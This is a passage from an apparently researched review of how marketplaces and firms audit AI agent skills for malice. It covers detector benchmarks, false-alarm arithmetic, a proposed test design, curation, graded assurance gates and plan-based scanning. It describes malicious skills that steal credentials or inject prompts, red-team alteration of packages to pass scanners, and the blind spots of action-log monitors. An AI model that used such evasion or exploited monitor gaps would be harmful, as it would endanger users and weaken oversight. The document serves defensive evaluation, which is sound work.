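The detectors had more trouble with harmless skills from new sources than with unfamiliar attacks. SkillScreen's recall was slightly higher on new sources than on new families, but it wrongly flagged far more harmless skills there. On the source split, the word classifier similarly missed only 37 of 839 malicious skills but flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones. Both detectors seem to have learned what harmless skills looked like in a few collections and to treat anything else as suspect. All but four of the 169 harmless skills used to set SkillScreen's threshold for the source split came from a single collection.

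In one of the unfamiliar sources, the harmless and malicious skills share a template and differ only in their commands. For example, a harmless skill shows free disk space where a malicious one deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless skills along with the 90 malicious ones. GPT-5.5, which had no training on the benchmark, flagged none of the harmless ones.

The source split has flaws too. Its harmless skills come from only two sources, and 38% of its malicious skills belong to families that also appear in training. It is a harder test of false alarms than the structural split, but the shared families make it an easier test of recall.

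The choice of threshold can also leak information. For the last column of the table, Huang and colleagues chose thresholds using the test results, which is impossible for new skills. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, SkillScreen flagged 56–64% of harmless skills from new sources, compared with 8–11% of those in the data used to choose the threshold.

Wang and colleagues also ran Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector on the source split, where the scanners found 2.5% and 0% of the malicious skills, respectively. Both had found nearly 90% in Zhao and colleagues' earlier test. Wang and colleagues' test used different skills, gave the scanners only each skill's main text and ran them without a language model, so neither pair of figures shows how well the tools perform in general.

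### False alarms when malicious packages are rare

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 packages and 1% are malicious. The 1% is an assumption, close to the highest of the hand-confirmed shares from large surveys. If p is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The next table applies this to the error rates that Guo and colleagues measured for Sentry's full scanner and VirusTotal.

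| | Sentry, full | VirusTotal |
| - | - | - |
| Recall | 98.4% | 21.6% |
| False-positive rate | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| Malicious packages found, of 100 | 98 | 22 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 harmless packages | 2,319 | 10 |
| Precision | 4% | 69% |
| Precision if 10% were malicious | 32% | 96% |
| Precision if 0.16% were malicious | 0.7% | 26% |

Sentry's precision on the benchmark was 80.5% because half of the skills there were malicious. On this marketplace, 24 of every 25 alarms would be false. Liu and colleagues' reviewers took 15 to 30 minutes per skill. At that rate, checking all of Sentry's alarms would take about 600 to 1,200 hours, and checking VirusTotal's 32 alarms 8 to 16 hours, but VirusTotal would leave 78 malicious packages on the marketplace. Sentry's scanner would be unsuitable for automatic blocking, though it could still be used to choose which packages to run in a sandbox.

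VirusTotal's 69% precision is uncertain because it depends on only four false positives among 4,000 harmless skills. The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.26%, which would put the precision between about 46% and 89%.

Huang and colleagues similarly estimate that, at 99% recall on the structural split, SkillScreen's precision would be 34% if 10% of skills were malicious and 4.5% if 1% were. They describe it as a way to select skills for review rather than as an alarm, a description that also fits most high-recall tools in these tests.

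### A proposed validation design

The design below is a proposal based on the weaknesses of these studies, none of which followed all of it. It assumes the tester is independent of the audit's developers. Before the test, the tester would write down what counts as malicious, which result counts as a flag, and which version of the audit and which language model are being tested.

An audit should be tested on packages newer than its rules and, if possible, newer than the training data of any language model it uses. Liu and colleagues did part of this by collecting their 200 test skills in the final week, after they had finalized their detection patterns. The tester should also keep the packages secret until the test is over and replace them afterwards, because developers can tune an audit to a set they have seen.

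If 1% of packages are malicious, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten. The tester therefore needs a random sample to measure false alarms and a separate collection of attacks to measure recall. Both should come from several marketplaces, and packages by the same publisher should be grouped so that near-copies don't count as separate successes.

Some test packages should come in matched pairs that are identical except for the stated purpose. The weather skill and the deployment skill from the BIV example could both contain the code that reads a cloud access key and uploads files to the user's cloud account. An audit that compares purpose with behaviour should question the weather skill and accept the deployment skill. The tester would count a pair as correct only if both verdicts were right, so a tool that flags everything would score zero. Pairs with the same purpose but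 different commands, like those in the disk-space template, would test whether the audit reads the commands at all.

An audit that uses a language model can give different verdicts on the same package. When Liu and colleagues ran their classifier three times, 94.5% of the verdicts were identical, and agreement fell to 91.0% when they reworded the prompt. The tester should run the audit several times on each package and report how often the verdict changes. If users will run it only once, the main result should be the average over single runs, because a majority vote would make the audit look more consistent than it is in use.

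Two people should label each package independently, using its files and a record of its behaviour, without seeing the audit's verdict. The tester should publish how closely their labels agreed before any discussion, then ask a third person to settle the disagreements. Raters should be allowed to answer "can't tell", because forcing a choice would hide doubt about intent. At 15 to 30 minutes per package, two raters would need a combined 500 to 1,000 hours for 1,000 packages, so labelling is likely to be the most expensive part of the validation.

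Attackers can study a published audit and change their packages until they pass, so a member of the test team should try to do the same with a fixed number of attempts. Someone should confirm that each altered package is still harmful. SkillScreen's recall fell from 99.8% to 87.0% on one set of altered skills, even though Huang and colleagues had not adapted the skills to SkillScreen's responses. The test team should report the number of attempts and the recall before and after the changes, but share its methods for evading the audit privately with the developers.

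A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that an audit rarely misses malicious packages. By the same formula used for repeated sandbox runs, an audit that misses 1% of malicious packages has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300 in a test. If an audit catches all 300, its miss rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence.

| Malicious packages tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
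| - | - |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms, so a tester would need about 3,000 harmless packages with no false alarms to show a rate below 0.1%. It also applies to the 18 repositories that Holzbauer and colleagues' reviewers judged harmless. Even if both reviewers were right about all 18, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

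The bounds hold only if the test packages are independent. Most of the 703 real attacks in *MalSkillBench* came from two accounts. If each account's attacks are counted as one case, at most 136 cases remain, and an audit that caught them all could still miss about 2% of attacks from new publishers.

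## What does a clean audit result justify?

A pass means that a particular tool, run with particular settings, found nothing in the package serious enough to report. The companies that run these tools claim little more. OpenClaw calls its screening one layer among several and advises users, even after a clean scan, to check the permissions a skill requests and to start with publishers they trust. Cisco warns in its *Skill Scanner* documentation that the tool "does not certify security" and that human review remains essential. According to *Review Skill Scan Results*, Palo Alto Networks' commercial scanner marks a skill "allowed" if it passes every blocking rule the customer has configured, so the same skill could pass at one firm and fail at another.

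### How much a pass lowers the risk

The error rates from *MalSkillBench* give a rough idea of what a pass is worth. If p is again the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the chance that a package is malicious even though it passed is:

p(1 − R) / (p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − F))

If 1 in 100 packages is malicious, a package that passes VirusTotal still has about a 1 in 127 chance of being malicious. For a package that passes Sentry's full scanner, the chance is about 1 in 4,700, although Sentry raises far more false alarms.

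Both figures apply only if the attacker hasn't prepared for the tool. If the attacker has altered a package until it passes, the pass is almost no evidence that the package is safe.

### Scanning or curation

In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it got malicious test skills past ClawHub's screening, Cisco's scanner and all three audits on skills.sh. It concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills.

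Part of its argument is that a published scanner is a fixed target, which attackers can test against as often as they like. Strong language models are also expensive to run on every skill, so operators are tempted to use weaker ones. The same instruction can be useful in one workplace and harmful in another, and even a better model couldn't tell which unless it knew where the skill would run.

Trail of Bits advises organisations to keep agents that do sensitive work away from public marketplaces. It recommends using curated collections instead, pinning each skill to a fixed version and controlling who can add or update skills. It maintains a curated collection itself, but it also contributed improvements to Cisco's scanner and expects better scanners to help "at the margins".

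Its best example is Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, which each include a script that helps LibreOffice run inside a restricted environment. The script makes LibreOffice load extra compiled code, a technique malware also uses. Cisco's language model rated the problem low based on the explanation in the script, while one of Cisco's pattern rules rated it medium. An attacker can exploit a scanner that relies on such explanations by writing one, but a scanner that ignores them may block an official skill. Knowing who published the skill removes much of the doubt, but the code alone can't show that.

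Scanning does better against attackers who don't adapt. One campaign accounted for nearly all the malicious skills that Koi first found on ClawHub, and VirusTotal caught almost every real malware-delivery skill in *MalSkillBench*. OpenClaw says it also automatically bans publishers of known malware. When one account publishes hundreds of skills, as happened on ClawHub, detecting one of them can lead to a ban that stops many attacks. That alone makes an imperfect filter well worth having. But a mass campaign can also get through, as TrojanPony did, and so can more specialised attacks. Of the five malicious skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub after screening began, two delivered password-stealing malware and another two made money for their creators by manipulating the agent.

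Curation doesn't remove the need for an audit either, because the curator has to decide what to let in. Under the checklist in Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, the reviewer reads every file, runs the scripts in a sandbox, looks for instructions that hide actions from the user, and checks where web addresses lead. A skill's author should not review it. At the speed of Liu and colleagues' experts, reviewing 50 skills would take 12 to 25 hours, and reviewing Koc and colleagues' whole ClawHub snapshot would take roughly 17,000 to 34,000 hours, not counting updates. Curation is therefore practical for a company's own collection but not for an open marketplace, and even a curator will probably want a scanner to decide what to read first.

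The software company Red Hat (2026) goes further than Trail of Bits by writing, in a guide to securing Claude Code plugins, that prompt injection through a plugin's skill files "has no automated defense". Sentry's scanner found nearly all the prompt injections in *MalSkillBench*, so the claim is too strong if it refers to detection, though it is reasonable if it means a defence that still works when the attacker knows about it. Red Hat offers users a five-minute manual audit, which is much shorter than the expert reviews and will presumably miss more.

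### Graded assurance

An agent's freedom could also depend on how strong the evidence for a skill is. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes four levels for this purpose. He argues that people who have to approve every risky action will soon approve everything without reading it, so an agent should ask for approval only for what nobody has verified.

Each skill would list its capabilities, such as reading a certain folder or connecting to a named server. A gate between the agent and the outside world would check every action. At every level, the gate would allow actions it can undo, such as a file change it is holding in memory. The level would matter for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file on someone else's server.

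| Level | Evidence needed | Irreversible actions allowed without asking a person |
| - | - | - |
| Unverified | None | None |
| Declared | An approved signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed capabilities | Those on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | Those on the list, but the session stops if the log and the observed changes disagree |
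| Formal | A proof, which a computer can check, that the skill stays within its list | Same as tested |

The operator sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't raise it. Any change to the skill's contents cancels the test result. A skill with only a valid signature remains unverified.

The agent gains the most freedom at the "declared" level, where the only evidence is one signer's examination. The two higher levels add evidence and monitoring but no new permissions, so one careless signer could remove most of the approval requests for a malicious skill. Metere is also inconsistent about capabilities missing from the list, which are denied outright in one passage but can be approved by a person in another.

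To reach "tested", a skill has to run with several agents whose instructions push them to delete and alter files. A program then compares the changes it finds in the files with the irreversible actions that the log records as approved and completed. The skill passes if the two match exactly in every round, in both the type of action and its target. If the log records only the deletion of notes.txt but budget.txt has disappeared as well, the skill fails.

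This comparison can miss a skill that reads a secret and sends it out by a hidden route, because no file changes. It also can't detect harmful content written to an approved file. Metere acknowledges both limits. The first is serious because many malicious skills are designed to steal credentials.

The gate and log are implemented in enclawed, an open-source program tested by Metere, who works at a company also called enclawed. In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison raised no alarm in the 5,400 clean runs and caught all 21,600 planted faults. But the faults were of four kinds that the comparison catches by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. In a second test, language models from ten families wrote 4,816 attacks and 4,908 harmless requests. The open-source version stopped 76.3% of the attacks with no false alarms, and a version with extra monitoring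 stopped 80.2% with false alarms on 0.6% of the harmless requests. Metere attributes the misses to attacks that the models had failed to make harmful.

Neither test assigned levels to real skills, so there is no evidence yet that "tested" skills do less harm than "unverified" ones. Metere calls the formal level aspirational. A proof is also easier to imagine for a skill's code than for its written instructions. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) describes a system whose top tier requires a certificate that a program cannot cause outside effects. A language model interprets a skill's written instructions, and a certificate for the skill's code would not cover how the model responds to them.

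*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) instead grades how closely people supervise each skill. The agent may draft actions but not take them, act once a person approves each draft, act while a person checks a sample, or act freely with an audit afterwards. For example, a sales agent could assess new customers freely but only draft contract terms. The proposal does not specify how a skill's record should change its level. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades the independence of the evidence, from a reading of the firm's own documents, to tests by the firm, to tests by a qualified outside assessor. Metere's levels would benefit from that distinction, because even a careful signer may have a reason to approve a skill if they work for its author.

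### Who gets checked

ClawHub scans every public skill, whoever installs it, but Anthropic offers scanning only on Enterprise plans, according to its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. The scan is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. Claude reviews each third-party skill or plugin when someone uploads or edits it. A pass lets the package install normally, a warning adds a banner that the user must acknowledge, and a fail blocks the package.

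The scan doesn't cover MCP servers, skills that were in the organisation before scanning began, or organisations with certain privacy settings, including those for US health data. It also doesn't cover skills that developers upload through Anthropic's API. Anthropic says a pass "isn't a guarantee" that a skill is safe in every respect, and it gives no recall or false-positive rate.

A pass can nevertheless replace a person's approval. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes what has to happen before an ordinary member's skill appears in the library for the whole organisation. The usual defaults are:

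| Plan | Automatic scan | Needed before publication |
| - | - | - |
| Enterprise, scanning on | Yes | A pass |
| Enterprise, scanning off | No | An owner's approval |
| Team | No | Nothing |

An Enterprise customer that turns on scanning may therefore lose human review unless an owner asks for it. This fits poorly with Anthropic's advice that scanning "complements, but doesn't replace" its review checklist. Anthropic's pages also differ on whether an owner can overrule a fail. The scanning page describes an "Allow anyway" button that is gradually reaching customers, but according to the page on managing skills, nobody can currently approve a blocked skill for the organisation.

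Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises the restriction to Enterprise plans, which it says require at least 20 seats, and notes that Microsoft scans every extension in its VS Code marketplace for free. The criticism is fair, because a ten-person firm is less likely to have someone who can review code. But Novaknown goes too far in claiming that the only control a Team customer can enforce is to turn off skill creation. According to Anthropic, an owner can require review before anything enters the shared library, and the reviewer sees every file. This review doesn't cover skills that employees keep for themselves or share directly with colleagues.

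### A skill that needs credentials and network access

Suppose a company wants a skill that downloads its invoices from an online accounting service. The skill asks for network access and an access token, which works like a password. An audit finds nothing malicious but reports both requests. Anthropic's guide rates network access as a high concern and tells reviewers to consider the combined risk when a skill can read files and use the network.

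Blocking the skill would prevent any theft, but the same rule would block almost every skill that logs in to an online service. On ClawHub, SkillSpector reported a problem in 32,856 skills, or 48.7%, while the marketplace ultimately judged only 206 skills malicious. OpenClaw therefore treats SkillSpector's findings as advice and doesn't block skills on them alone. Blocking makes sense for known malware, or if the invoice skill sends the token to an address unrelated to the accounting service.

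A warning keeps the skill available but leaves the decision to a user who may know less than the auditor. ClawHub rates more than a third of its skills suspicious, probably too many for each warning to get much attention. "This skill uses credentials" doesn't much help someone who wants to download invoices, but a warning that names the server receiving the token gives them something to check.

Restricting permissions limits the damage even if the audit was wrong. The company could issue a token that only permits reading invoices and expires after an hour. It could also allow connections only to the accounting service. The restriction has to cover the whole agent, including its browser. Metere's gate could enforce a list of permitted servers, but his "tested" level would not show that the token was safe from a hidden leak.

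In a human review, someone other than the author would read the files, run the skill with a fake token and check that it contacts only the accounting service. Whether the review is worth paying for depends on which audit the skill passed and how much the company would lose if the token were stolen. If a review costs $50 and the theft of an unrestricted token would cost $100,000, then at the 1% prevalence used above, the expected loss after a VirusTotal pass is about $790. The review is then worth paying for even if it catches only half of malicious skills. After a pass from Sentry's scanner, the expected loss is about $21, and the review is hard to justify unless the company expects an attacker who has prepared for the scanner.

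If the restricted token would expose only $5,000 worth of information, the expected loss after a VirusTotal pass falls to about $39. The company should restrict the token first, then pay for a review if the skill needs more access than the restricted token allows, for example to make payments. Anthropic recommends a full security review for every update. An update that asks for a broader token would also change the expected loss.
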